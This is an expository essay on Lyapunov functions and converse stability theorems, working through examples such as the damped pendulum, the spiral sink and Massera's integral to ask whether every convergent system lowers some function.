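# Converse Lyapunov theorems, Conley's decomposition and the implicit objectives of convergent systems

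## What are attractors, stability and Lyapunov functions?

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every trajectory of a system until the system settles. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to prove that a system settles, generalising the energy of a mechanical system. Later mathematicians proved a kind of converse, that every system that settles, in a sense that needs some care, has such a function. This raises the question of whether every system that settles is pursuing something. Few people would say that a marble settling in a bowl has a goal, but in *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint uses the name "optimizing system" for what dynamical systems theory calls a system with attractors, and he counts a ball rolling into a valley as one. Whether that is a discovery or a loose use of words depends on exactly what "settles"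 and "lowers a function" mean.

### States, trajectories and equilibria

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what happens next. A pendulum needs two, the angle from the vertical and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum swinging through the bottom and one hanging there at rest have the same angle but move differently afterward.

A differential equation x' = f(x), where x' is the rate of change of x over time, assigns a velocity f(x) to each state x. The trajectory from a starting state is the path that follows those velocities. The flow φ combines all the trajectories into one function, where φ(t, x) is the state that the system reaches from x after time t. If a thousand identical pendulums start in different states, the flow gives the state of each one a second later.

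An equilibrium is a state with f(x) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. A pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing straight up, if angles a full turn apart count as the same.

### Two properties, and why settling needs both

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Precisely, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it for all later time. The bottom position of a frictionless pendulum is stable because a small push only makes the pendulum swing a little, forever. The balanced upright position is unstable, since even the slightest push can tip the pendulum over.

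Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start near enough to the equilibrium to converge to it. Friction at the pivot or air drag brings the hanging pendulum back to rest, so its equilibrium at the bottom is asymptotically stable. Without either, the pendulum keeps swinging once disturbed, and the equilibrium is only stable.

Convergence does not imply the first condition. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give an example in the plane, which in polar coordinates is r' = r(1 − r), θ' = sin²(θ/2). Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. But the motion around the unit circle goes only one way, so a trajectory that starts slightly past the end point, at a small positive angle, has to travel round the whole circle and arrive from the other side. This happens however small δ is.

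No Lyapunov function can exist for that end point. Such a function V would be continuous, have its minimum at the end point and decrease along every other trajectory. But a trajectory can start so close to the end point that V is lower there than on the far side of the circle. The trajectory still passes through the far side, so V would have to increase along the way. A system can therefore converge without having a Lyapunov function, so "settles" has to mean asymptotic stability, which requires both that trajectories converge to the end point and that those starting near it stay near it.

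### Attractors and basins

A system can also settle onto something larger than a point. The pendulum of a clock, driven by the escapement, settles into a steady swing, and the loop of states it repeats corresponds to the rest position of an undriven pendulum. In general, an attractor is a compact invariant set that is asymptotically stable, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Strange attractor*. Invariant means that the flow carries the set onto itself, and compact means, in ordinary space, that the set is bounded and includes its edge. Nearness and convergence now refer to distance from the set.

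Not everyone uses "attractor" this way. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, reports that writers in the 1950s applied the word to single points, and that a 1964 paper by Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert seems to have been the first to study attractors of more than one point. That paper allowed unstable attractors, but Milnor notes that most later authors required some form of stability. He thought this too restrictive. For the map that sends x to x² − c, with c about 1.4012, almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to the same dust-like set. Yet points that never converge to it lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, so the set is not asymptotically stable, even though simulations appear to settle on it. Milnor's own definition requires, roughly, that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of converging to the set, and that no part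 of the set be superfluous.

The stricter usage suits Lyapunov functions, for the reason the circle example showed. Charles Conley, the American mathematician who extended Lyapunov's idea to flows in general, also used it. McGehee (1998) notes in *Attractors* that Conley's attractors correspond to the classical asymptotically stable sets. However, the stricter usage excludes cases like Milnor's dust.

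The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to the attractor. A ball released inside a valley rolls to the bottom, but one released beyond the rim rolls somewhere else. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example x' = −x + x³. Trajectories that start between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and those that start beyond −1 or 1 go to infinity, so the basin of 0 is the open interval (−1, 1). Basins are always open sets, so a small enough disturbance to a state in the basin leaves it in the basin. For the damped pendulum, the basin of the bottom position contains almost every state. The exceptions are the balanced upright state and the motions with exactly enough speed to climb to the top and stop there.

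### Lyapunov's direct method

Before Lyapunov, the best general result was Lagrange's, that a mechanical system without friction is stable at an equilibrium where its potential energy has a minimum. Dirichlet found a short proof using conservation of energy. *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability* (Hatvani, 2019) describes Lyapunov's discovery as realising that Dirichlet's proof works for any system of differential equations if someone can find an energy-like function for it.

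At the time, people commonly dropped all but the linear terms of the equations and studied the simplified system. In his 1892 memoir, translated into French as *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* (Liapounoff, 1907), Lyapunov objected that this replaces the problem with another that may have no connection with it, and he worked out when the replacement is legitimate. He also divided the available procedures into a first method, which depends on finding solutions of the equations, and a second method, now usually called the direct method, which does not.

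For an equilibrium at x = 0 of the system x' = f(x), the method needs a function V with continuous first derivatives and the following properties in some region around 0:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0, where ∇V is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of V.

If such a V exists, the equilibrium is stable. If V' is strictly negative in the region except at 0, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If these conditions hold in the whole space and V grows without limit as the state goes to infinity, the basin is the whole space.

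Textbooks define "Lyapunov function" differently. Dahleh and colleagues call V a Lyapunov function when V' ≤ 0. The question about goals concerns a stricter definition, in which V is a continuous function of the state that is lowest on the attractor and strictly decreases along every trajectory in the rest of the basin.

If V never increases along trajectories, the equilibrium is stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to it stay close. To see why, draw a small circle of radius ε around the equilibrium (a sphere in higher dimensions). V is continuous and positive on the circle, so it has a minimum value m > 0 there. Close to the equilibrium V is near 0, so V < m throughout some smaller disc of radius δ. A trajectory that starts in this disc has V below m from then on, so it can never reach the circle, where V is at least m.

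Since V strictly falls and cannot go below 0, it must approach some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would keep a minimum distance from the equilibrium, since V is small close by, and would stay in a closed shell around it. On that shell V' has a negative maximum, −γ, so V would fall by at least γ per unit of time and eventually drop below 0, which is impossible. Hence c = 0, and because V is 0 only at the equilibrium, the trajectory converges to it.

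Lyapunov's method does not require solving the equation. By the chain rule, the rate of change of V along a trajectory is ∇V · f, which can be computed from the present state because V has been chosen and the equation gives f. We can therefore check an inequality at each state instead of working out the whole future of each trajectory. This matters because usable formulas for solutions are rare. Tedrake remarks that even the damped pendulum has, in practice, no closed-form solution for the angle over time.

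The pendulum also shows what can go slightly wrong. With mass m, length l, damping b, angle θ and angular velocity ω, the energy measured from the bottom is

E = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ),

and the equation of motion gives E' = −bω². Without damping E is constant, which proves stability and rules out convergence. In fact no continuous function can strictly fall along a frictionless swing, because the swing returns to the state it started from and V would have to be lower than itself. (Conley's chain recurrence is the general notion of return that marks off where this obstacle applies.)

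With damping, E falls except at the moments when ω = 0. At the end of each swing the pendulum stops for an instant and no energy leaves it. This is harmless for the conclusion, since gravity sets the pendulum moving again at once, and a theorem of LaSalle makes the argument rigorous. But energy does not quite meet the strict definition. For a pendulum with convenient units (damping and gravity terms both equal to 1), Dahleh and colleagues offer a function that does, near the bottom:

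V = ½ω² + ½(θ + ω)² + 2(1 − cos θ), with V' = −(ω² + θ sin θ).

The right-hand side is negative at every state near the bottom except rest. This V has no obvious physical meaning, and energy, the familiar quantity, does not have the required property.

### The spiral sink

A simpler example will serve for most purposes. The spiral sink is the system

x' = −x − 2y, y' = 2x − y.

Its only equilibrium is the origin. Take V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Then

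V' = 2x·x' + 2y·y' = 2x(−x − 2y) + 2y(2x − y) = −2x² − 4xy + 4xy − 2y² = −2V.

The mixed terms cancel, and V' is negative everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without limit with distance from the origin, so the origin is an attractor and its basin is the whole plane. Solving V' = −2V gives V(t) = V(0)e^(−2t), so the distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−t).

In polar coordinates the system is r' = −r, θ' = 2, so the state circles the origin at constant angular speed as it approaches, and its path does not look like a descent. At (1, 0) the velocity is (−1, 2), twice as much sideways as inwards. The angle between the velocity and the straight line to the origin is about 63 degrees at every point except the origin. Along the trajectory from (1, 0), x falls past 0 to about −0.23, then turns back and keeps overshooting 0 by smaller and smaller amounts. Each full turn takes π units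 of time and reduces the distance from the origin to about 4 per cent of its previous value.

So V falls smoothly while the state circles the origin. The velocity is the sum of an inward part, (−x, −y), and a circling part, (−2y, 2x). The circling part is at right angles to the gradient of V, so it cancels out of V'. Changing the 2s in the system to 200s makes the state circle a hundred times faster, but V' = −2V still holds. V and its rate of fall therefore don't determine how fast the state circles or in which direction.

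### Direct and converse theorems

Every theorem proved so far shows that a system is stable if some function V satisfies two inequalities. These are called direct theorems. A converse theorem proves that if a system is stable, then a suitable V exists.

Only a converse theorem can justify the claim that every system that settles down is lowering some function, because direct theorems allow for systems that settle without lowering anything. Hatvani stresses that the direct method contains no algorithm for finding V, and he cites the Soviet mathematician Barbashin's view that finding a good one takes luck and art. An engineer who tries twenty candidates without success has learned nothing about whether the system is stable. Without a converse theorem, the engineer also doesn't know whether any other candidate could work, even if the system is stable.

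Lyapunov proved the first one himself, for linear systems x' = Ax with a constant matrix A. In the modern form given by Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, the origin is asymptotically stable if and only if, for every positive definite matrix Q, the equation

AᵀP + PA = −Q

has a positive definite solution P. (A symmetric matrix Q is positive definite if xᵀQx > 0 for every x other than 0.) The Lyapunov function is then V = xᵀPx, and V' = −xᵀQx. For the spiral sink, choosing Q as twice the identity matrix makes P the identity, and out comes x² + y² again. In the linear case, then, stability guarantees a Lyapunov function and a routine piece of algebra produces it.

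Nonlinear systems are harder, and the general question stayed open for decades after the 1892 memoir. By the end of the 1950s, Massera, Kurzweil and others had largely settled it for equilibria of ordinary differential equations. Kellett distinguishes the question they answered, whether V exists, from how to construct V, which was still a subject of research when he wrote.

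## Does every stable attractor have a Lyapunov function?

Every asymptotically stable attractor of an ordinary differential equation has a Lyapunov function V. The proof defines V at each state by following the trajectory that starts there and adding up its distance from the attractor over all future time. Most of the proof is devoted to ensuring that this total is finite.

### Linear systems

Lyapunov's converse theorem for linear systems x' = Ax rests on AᵀP + PA = −Q, now called the Lyapunov equation (Aᵀ, the transpose of A, is A with its rows and columns swapped). Once someone has picked Q, this is a set of simultaneous linear equations for the entries of P, and a computer can solve it by elimination. But P also has a formula:

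P = ∫₀^∞ e^(Aᵀt) Q e^(At) dt.

The matrix e^(At) takes the state at time 0 to the state at time t. Call the integrand M(t). By the product rule M' = AᵀM + MA, and integrating both sides from 0 to infinity gives AᵀP + PA on the right. On the left it gives the final value of M minus its initial value, which is 0 − Q, because an asymptotically stable linear system takes every state to the origin. In terms of states, the formula is

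V(x) = xᵀPx = ∫₀^∞ x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) dt.

If Q is the identity matrix, V is the squared distance from the origin, added up over all future time.

The system x' = −x + 4y, y' = −y shows why integrating over the future trajectory helps. From (0, 1), the distance from the origin dips slightly below 1, then grows to about 1.5 before it shrinks for good, so the squared distance is not a Lyapunov function. With Q equal to twice the identity, the Lyapunov equation gives V = x² + 4xy + 9y², which is the integral of twice the squared distance along the future trajectory. V is 9 at (0, 1), and that value already includes the temporary growth. One unit of time later, V has dropped to about 5.5, even though the state is about 1.5 from the origin.

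### Massera's integral

In 1949 the Uruguayan mathematician José Luis Massera carried this idea over to nonlinear systems. His function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt,

where φ(t, x) is again the state reached from x after time t, |·| is the distance from the target, and α is a continuous function that is 0 at 0 and positive elsewhere.

It is easy to see that V falls. After a time s the system is at φ(s, x), and what lies ahead of it is the future of x with the first s units of time removed. So

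V(φ(s, x)) = ∫ₛ^∞ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt = V(x) − ∫₀ˢ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt,

and differentiating with respect to s at s = 0 gives V' = −α(|x|). This is negative everywhere except on the target. The calculation uses nothing about the equation except that the present state determines the future.

V is also 0 on the target and positive elsewhere, so the remaining step is to show that V is finite and continuous. Trajectories that start close together stay close for any fixed period, so the first T units of time contribute almost equally to their integrals. The contribution after T must also be small for all of them at once. Convergence alone does not guarantee this, since there may be no common bound on how long neighbouring trajectories take to arrive.

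Because the target is stable, it has a neighbourhood so small that trajectories starting there stay within ε of the target. Every state in the basin reaches this neighbourhood at some time, and by continuity the states in a small patch around it are also there at that time. Finitely many patches cover any compact part of the basin, so after the longest of their times, every trajectory from that part stays within ε of the target. *Attractors of Local Semiflows on Topological Spaces* (Li, Xiong and Wang, 2015) uses a covering argument of this kind. Since the argument works for every ε, a single decreasing function g(t), with limit 0, bounds the distance from the target for all trajectories that start in that compact part.

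On the one-way circle, every trajectory converges to the end point, but the end point is not stable. Massera's integral with α(s) = s² equals 4(2π − θ) there, so it jumps from 0 at the end point to almost 8π just past it.

The same proof works when the target is a loop or a more complicated compact set instead of a point, with |x| now meaning the distance from x to the set. Li and colleagues prove a converse theorem for attractors in spaces that have no notion of distance, and *Intrinsic Construction of Lyapunov Functions on Riemannian Manifold* (2020) uses Massera's integral on curved spaces.

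### Why α needs care

The obvious choice is α(s) = s², as in the linear case. It works whenever the distance shrinks exponentially. For x' = −x³ it fails. The solution from x is

x(t) = x/√(1 + 2x²t),

so the squared distance is x²/(1 + 2x²t). For large t this is close to 1/(2t), whose integral grows like a logarithm, and V would be infinite at every state except 0. With α(s) = s⁴ the integrand is x⁴/(1 + 2x²t)², and the integral is x²/2. That is a perfectly good Lyapunov function, and V' = x · (−x³) = −x⁴, as it should be.

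Narter and Incer (2026), in *On a Gradation for Asymptotic Stability*, point out that this kind of slow convergence appears at a Hopf bifurcation, the threshold at which a resting state can give way to a steady oscillation. The linear damping vanishes there, and if the cubic term is stabilising, the distance shrinks only like t^(−1/2). If the cubic term also vanishes and a fifth-power term takes over, the distance shrinks like t^(−1/4), and then s⁴ fails too.

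No power of s works as α(s) for every system. Narter and Incer allow for convergence slower than any power of t, such as 1/log t. Solutions of x' = −x²e^(−1/x) with x > 0 converge to 0 this way. Every power of the distance has an infinite integral along these solutions, but α(s) = e^(−2/s) gives V = e^(−1/x). So α has to be extremely flat near 0 when convergence is this slow.

Massera proved that a suitable α always exists. His lemma starts from two functions. One is g, which is positive, continuous and strictly decreasing to 0. The other is h, which is positive, continuous and nondecreasing. The lemma provides an α such that α and its derivative α' are both continuous, strictly increasing and 0 at 0, together with constants k₁ and k₂ such that

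∫₀^∞ α(u(t)) dt ≤ k₁ and ∫₀^∞ α'(u(t)) h(t) dt ≤ k₂

for every continuous u with 0 ≤ u(t) ≤ g(t).

In the application, u(t) is the distance from the target along a trajectory, and g(t) is the bound that all the trajectories share. The constant k₁ therefore keeps V finite. One α that achieves this is α(s) = e^(−g⁻¹(s)), where g⁻¹(s) is the latest time at which a trajectory can still be at distance s. Then α(g(t)) = e^(−t), so the integral is at most 1 however slowly g decreases. The constant k₂ bounds the derivatives of V. A small shift in the starting state can grow over time, typically by no more than an exponential factor h(t), and α' has to shrink fast enough to outweigh this growth.

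Taro Yoshizawa, a Japanese mathematician, found a function that avoids the integral altogether:

V(x) = sup over t ≥ 0 of α(|φ(t, x)|)e^(ct), with c > 0.

The supremum is roughly the largest value the expression takes. Teel and Praly (2000), in *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate*, combine this construction with Eduardo Sontag's result that a suitable rescaling of distance turns any uniform convergence into exponential convergence. When x' = −x³, for example, 1/x² grows at the constant rate 2, so the rescaled distance e^(−1/x²) shrinks exactly like e^(−2t).

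If the rescaled distance shrinks at least like e^(−2t) and c = 1, the product in Yoshizawa's formula eventually stays below its starting value. It therefore reaches its maximum within a finite time, which is often quite short, as Hafstein, Kellett and Li (2013) stress. Moving along the trajectory for a time s multiplies V by at most e^(−s), so V decreases.

Massera's integral can sometimes stop at a finite time too. Suppose there is a single length of time d after which every trajectory is closer to the target than it was. Integrating the distance to the target over the next d units of time then gives a Lyapunov function, because the integral's rate of change is the distance at time d minus the distance now, which is negative. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) develops this idea.

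### From Persidskii to Kurzweil

The first general converse theorem was about stability without convergence. According to Jarník, Schwabik and colleagues (2006), in *Eighty Years of Jaroslav Kurzweil*, K. P. Persidskii proved it in 1937. His function V(t, x) is the closest that the trajectory now at x has come to the equilibrium since some fixed starting time. This minimum never increases along a trajectory. Stability keeps V away from 0 when x is away from the equilibrium, since a trajectory that had once been very close to the equilibrium would still be close.

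Massera's 1949 theorem covered asymptotic stability for differentiable equations that are either time-independent or periodic in time. Around the same time, Barbashin used a different method to construct a Lyapunov function V for time-independent equations, with as many derivatives as the equation's right-hand side.

Equations that change with time in other ways remained a problem until 1954, when I. G. Malkin noticed that Lyapunov's original conditions for asymptotic stability imply convergence that is uniform in the starting time. A converse can therefore hold only when convergence is uniform. The equation x' = −x/(1 + t) does not meet this requirement. Every trajectory converges to 0, but one that starts at time t₀ takes 1 + t₀ units of time to get halfway, and this time grows without limit as t₀ increases. When convergence is uniform, Massera's integral works for time-dependent equations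 as well. Barbashin and Krasovskii then extended the result from a neighbourhood of the equilibrium to convergence from a whole prescribed region. For equations that do not change with time, asymptotic stability is automatically uniform, and V does not depend on time either.

The strongest results of the decade arrived almost together. Kellett gives the submission dates as 6 July 1955 for the Czech mathematician Jaroslav Kurzweil and 30 August 1955 for Massera. Both papers appeared in 1956, and both prove that an infinitely differentiable V exists even if the right-hand side f is only continuous. (The smoothing step is a subject of its own.)

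Continuity of f does not guarantee that a starting state has only one trajectory. The equation x' = √|x|, for example, allows a system at 0 to stay there for any length of time and then leave. Massera assumed uniqueness, which made his proof much shorter. Kurzweil (1956), in *On the inversion of Ljapunov's second theorem on stability of motion*, did without it, by taking the supremum of Massera's integral over all the solutions from x:

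V(x) = sup over solutions φ from x of ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(t)|) dt.

This V(x) is the supremum of the integral over all solutions starting at x, and it still decreases along every solution. Suppose a solution goes from x to y. Attaching this piece to the front of any solution from y gives a solution from x, so V(x) is at least V(y) plus the integral over the piece. That integral is positive, so V(y) is less than V(x).

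In the 1960s mathematicians extended the converse theorems to closed sets and to more abstract systems, and five books in English made the method widely known in the West. Kellett is tempted to credit Sputnik for the rush to translate Soviet work, though he also mentions the founding of an international federation for automatic control in 1957.

### Zubov's method and the edge of the basin

Massera's integral also shows where the basin ends. States near the edge take longer and longer to come close to the attractor, with no upper limit, so the integral, now called W, goes to infinity there. The Soviet mathematician V. I. Zubov worked with the function V = 1 − e^(−W), which is 0 on the attractor and approaches 1 at the edge of the basin. Since W' = −α(|x|), the chain rule gives

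∇V(x) · f(x) = −α(|x|)(1 − V(x)).

This is a partial differential equation for V that doesn't involve trajectories. Kellett states Zubov's theorem in a slightly more general form, with −h(x)(1 − V(x))√(1 + |f(x)|²) on the right-hand side, where h is continuous, 0 at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable with basin D if and only if the equation holds for some such h and some continuous V that is positive in D except at the equilibrium, stays below 1 in D, and tends to 1 at the edge of D.

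The system x' = −x + x³, whose basin is the interval (−1, 1), is simple enough to solve. With α(s) = 2s², Massera's integral is W = −ln(1 − x²), so V = x². Direct calculation confirms it:

V' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2x²(1 − V).

V reaches 1 exactly at −1 and 1. Someone who did not know the basin could have read it off from V.

Most equations are harder to solve, and solving a partial differential equation is seldom easier than following trajectories. Kellett does not consider Zubov's method constructive in the way the Lyapunov equation is, but he notes that the freedom to choose h has made the method useful in many cases.

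### What plain stability does not give

Persidskii's function depends on the clock as well as on the state, and this is not always avoidable. Kellett notes that a stable equilibrium need not have a time-independent Lyapunov function even if the equation itself does not change with time. (Here "Lyapunov function" has the weaker meaning, in which V need only never increase.)

The system x' = x³ sin²(π/x), with x' = 0 at x = 0, has equilibria at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A trajectory that starts between two adjacent equilibria rises towards the higher one and never passes it, so a trajectory that starts below 1/n stays below 1/n. The negative side is a mirror image, so 0 is stable.

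Suppose that a continuous V(x) is 0 at 0, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts just above 1/3 approaches 1/2, so V just above 1/3 is at least V(1/2), and by continuity V(1/3) is too. The same argument applies to every pair 1/(n+1) and 1/n, so V(1/n) is at least V(1) for every n. Since 1/n tends to 0, continuity implies that V(0) is at least V(1), which is positive. This contradicts V(0) = 0, so no such V exists.

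Persidskii's function avoids this problem because the climb takes infinitely long. A system that is at 0.4 after a long time must have started very near 1/3, so V(t, 0.4) falls towards 1/3 as t increases but never goes below it.

Even a time-dependent Lyapunov function may not exist if the climb takes only a finite time. Kurzweil and Vrkoč (1957), in *Об обращении теоремы Ляпунова об устойчивости и теоремы Персидского о равномерной устойчивости*, build a similar ladder of equilibria, with rungs at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A trajectory that starts just above one rung reaches the next in finite time and stops there, merging with the trajectory already at rest on it. The equilibrium at 0 is stable, uniformly in the starting time, but the equation has no continuous Lyapunov function, time-dependent or not. They also prove that such an equilibrium does have a continuous Lyapunov function, possibly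 time-dependent, if exactly one solution passes through each point.

These examples are consistent with the claim about attractors, because none of their trajectories off the equilibrium converge to 0 from the positive side. But they show that convergence is needed to get a Lyapunov function that depends only on the state.

### V as the cost of the future

The quantity α(|x|) measures how far the state x is from the target. Massera's V(x) is the integral of this quantity over all future time along the trajectory that starts at x. V decreases as the system moves because the integral no longer includes the part of the trajectory already covered.

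Control theory uses the same kind of function when there is a choice of controls. *A converse Lyapunov theorem for almost sure stabilizability* deals with noisy systems that a controller can steer. Its V is the integral of a running cost over all future time, taken in the worst case over the noise and then minimized over the controls. In Massera's setting, each state has only one future, so V is the cost of that future and is the lowest possible cost only because there are no alternatives.

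The fare still to pay on a taxi ride behaves in much the same way. If the meter never stops, the remaining fare falls all the way to the destination, even during a detour in the wrong direction. It falls because the ride ends, whether or not the driver wants to keep the fare down.

Massera's V is also somewhat circular. Lyapunov's direct method was attractive because it proves stability without solving the equation, but computing V(x) from its definition requires following the trajectory from x for all future time. The proof that the integral is finite also assumes the convergence that a Lyapunov function is supposed to establish, so V cannot explain why the system converges. The integral is still useful as a source of candidate Lyapunov functions. *Computation of continuous and piecewise affine Lyapunov functions* (Björnsson, Giesl and colleagues, 2014) approximates it numerically.

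## When can the Lyapunov function be made smooth?

The Lyapunov functions constructed in converse proofs are not always differentiable. Yoshizawa's supremum, for example, can have a kink at a state where the maximum switches from one moment of the trajectory to another. A smooth function (one with derivatives of every order) can usually replace it. The exceptions are systems whose stability disappears under arbitrarily small errors, and some systems where the motion from a given state can be chosen.

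### Why smoothness matters

Lyapunov's test, ∇V · f < 0, requires V to have a gradient. As Kellett notes, the condition that V decreases along solutions makes sense for any V, but without a gradient, checking it may require the solutions themselves, which the direct method was meant to avoid.

A smooth V also tolerates errors in the equations. Suppose the true system is x' = f(x) + e, where e is an unknown error. Then

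V' = ∇V · f + ∇V · e ≤ ∇V · f + |∇V||e|,

so V still falls wherever |e| is smaller than the original rate of fall divided by |∇V|. For the spiral sink, with V = r² and r the distance from the origin, the rate of fall is 2r² and the gradient has length 2r. The tolerance is therefore r. An error of size 0.01 cannot stop V from falling until the state is within 0.01 of the origin, whatever direction the error takes.

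The tolerance usually shrinks near the target, sometimes very fast. For x' = −x³ and V = x²/2, the tolerance is |x|³, which is only 0.001 at x = 0.1, and a constant push of 0.001 does create a new resting point there. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a system withstands errors whose permitted size depends on the state and may go to zero at the target, since requiring it to withstand errors of some fixed size everywhere would be too strict.

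### Inclusions and comparison functions

A differential inclusion x' ∈ F(x) handles all such errors at once. It assigns each state x a set F(x) of allowed velocities, and a solution is any path whose velocity at almost every moment belongs to the set for its current state. For a boat in an unknown current of up to half a knot, F(x) is a disc of radius half a knot centred on the velocity the engine alone would give. For a system that moves in steps, a difference inclusion x⁺ ∈ F(x) uses F(x) as the set of allowed next states x⁺.

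In continuous time, the theory usually requires each F(x) to be nonempty, compact and convex, and F to be upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that, for any ε > 0, every velocity in F(y) is within ε of F(x) when y is close enough to x. F may therefore be suddenly larger at one state than at its neighbours, but not suddenly smaller.

Many solutions can start from one state, so stability has two versions. Strong stability requires every solution to stay near the target and converge to it, while weak stability requires this of at least one solution from each state. The strong version suits systems subject to disturbances, and the weak version suits systems that a controller steers.

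Comparison functions put staying near and converging into one inequality. A function β(s, t) belongs to class KL if it is continuous and strictly increasing in s with β(0, t) = 0, and continuous and strictly decreasing to 0 as t grows. The estimate

|φ(t, x)| ≤ β(|x|, t)

then bounds the distance from the target at time t by a quantity that is small when the starting distance is small and fades with time. For the spiral sink, β(s, t) = se^(−t) works, and for x' = −x³, β(s, t) = s/√(1 + 2s²t) does. On the one-way circle no β can work, since β(s, 0) would have to be at least 2, the distance to the far side, for every small s.

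### Smooth exactly when robust

Teel and Praly allow errors in both the system's position and its velocity. Let δ(x) be continuous, and positive away from the target. At state x, the perturbed system may use any velocity available to the original system within distance δ(x) of x, plus any vector of length up to δ(x). Teel and Praly then take the closed convex hull of these velocities to keep the set convex. The stability is robust if, for some such δ, every solution of the perturbed inclusion still satisfies a class KL estimate.

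Their theorem covers inclusions that meet the regularity conditions. Strong stability is robust if and only if all solutions continue for all future time and a smooth V exists that lies between two increasing functions of the distance from the target and satisfies

∇V(x) · w ≤ −V(x) for every w in F(x).

The exponential rate on the right is not a real restriction, because V can be rescaled to decay exponentially even when the state converges more slowly, as in x' = −x³.

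The earlier calculation with e also shows that a smooth V implies robustness. V is positive away from the target and its gradient is continuous, so we can choose δ(x) small enough at each state that the perturbation cancels at most half of the decrease in V.

The other direction is harder to prove. Because of robustness, Teel and Praly can fit another inclusion between F and its perturbed version. This larger inclusion is locally Lipschitz, meaning its set of velocities changes at most in proportion to the change in state, and all its solutions still converge. They then apply Yoshizawa's supremum to it. The resulting V can have kinks, but its slopes are bounded on any compact region away from the target. If they applied the supremum to F itself, V could have jumps.

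The last step replaces V(x) by a weighted average of V over a small ball around x, which removes the kinks. This average must still decrease as x moves. When x moves with velocity w, the whole ball moves with velocity w, but V is only known to decrease at a neighbouring point if that point moves with one of its own permitted velocities. By the Lipschitz property, each neighbour has a permitted velocity close to w, so on a small enough ball the error from the mismatch is smaller than the rate at which V decreases. V decreases slowly close to the target, so the balls must shrink there, and the proof blends averages over balls of different sizes.

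Kellett and Teel (2005) proved the corresponding equivalence for discrete time in *On the robustness of KL-stability for difference inclusions*. The decrease condition becomes V(x⁺) ≤ V(x)/e for every possible next state x⁺, where e is now Euler's number. The sets F(x) need not be convex.

### When robustness is automatic

The equivalence builds on several theorems that each supplied a smooth V under particular assumptions. Kurzweil (1956) treated equations whose right-hand side is only continuous by enlarging them into inclusions. F. W. Wilson (1969) obtained a smooth V for closed sets that may be unbounded. Lin, Sontag and Wang (1996) treated equations x' = f(x, d) in which a disturbance d varies arbitrarily within a compact set and f is locally Lipschitz in x. Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern (1998) dropped the Lipschitz condition and proved that, for an inclusion that meets only the regularity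 conditions above, an equilibrium is strongly asymptotically stable if and only if a smooth V exists.

Teel and Praly recovered these results by showing that robustness holds whenever F is locally Lipschitz away from the target. It also holds whenever the target is compact, even if F is only upper semicontinuous. So for a differential equation with a continuous right-hand side, every attractor in the sense used here has a smooth Lyapunov function on its basin and remains an attractor under some small state-dependent error.

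The regularity conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Schönlein (2018), in *Asymptotic Stability and Smooth Lyapunov Functions*, considers fluid networks, which approximate queues by tanks of liquid. The simplest has one tank, whose level x falls at rate 1 until the tank is empty and then stays at 0. The velocity jumps from −1 to 0, so the inclusion is not upper semicontinuous at 0. Schönlein proves that a smooth V still exists, using an assumption about neighbouring trajectories instead of one about F. The jump is harmless in this example because the level could not fall below 0 even if −1 counted as a possible velocity there.

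A more general notion of stability has proved harder. In "stability with respect to two measures", one function ω₁ measures how far the system has to go and another, ω₂, measures how far away it started:

ω₁(φ(t, x)) ≤ β(ω₂(x), t).

This allows part of the state to settle while the rest does not. For example, a car on cruise control may approach its set speed while its position grows forever, and ω₁ can measure only the error in speed. The equivalence between smoothness and robustness also holds for two measures, but Teel and Praly did not know in 2000 whether every such stability property is robust. Kellett still listed the general question as open in 2015 for both differential and difference inclusions, although the answer was known to be yes for locally Lipschitz differential inclusions and continuous difference inclusions.

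### A convergent system with no continuous Lyapunov function

Discontinuous rules can break the pattern completely. Consider a system in the plane that moves in steps. From a state (x, y) at distance r from the origin, the next state is

- (0, 2r) if x ≠ 0,
- (0, y/2) if x = 0.

A trajectory that starts at distance r from the origin, but not on the vertical axis, jumps to a point on that axis at distance 2r and then halves its distance at every step. It stays within 2r of the origin and converges to it, so the origin is asymptotically stable and its basin is the whole plane.

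Suppose a continuous V strictly decreased along every trajectory outside the origin. From (ε, 1), with ε small and nonzero, the next state is (0, 2√(1 + ε²)), where V must be lower. Letting ε go to 0 gives V(0, 2) ≤ V(0, 1). But the system also moves from (0, 2) to (0, 1), so V(0, 1) < V(0, 2), which is a contradiction.

The same near-return shows how small errors can destroy the convergence. Suppose an error shifts the state sideways by some δ > 0 after every step. Every later step then begins off the axis and at least doubles the state's distance from the origin. The state goes to infinity however small the shifts are, even if they are smaller near the origin.

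The system still lowers a discontinuous function, the sum of all present and future distances from the origin. This sum is 2|y| on the axis and 5r everywhere else, and it falls by the current distance r at each step. The claim that every convergent system lowers a function therefore holds here only if discontinuous functions are allowed, and a discontinuous function does not guarantee robustness to errors.

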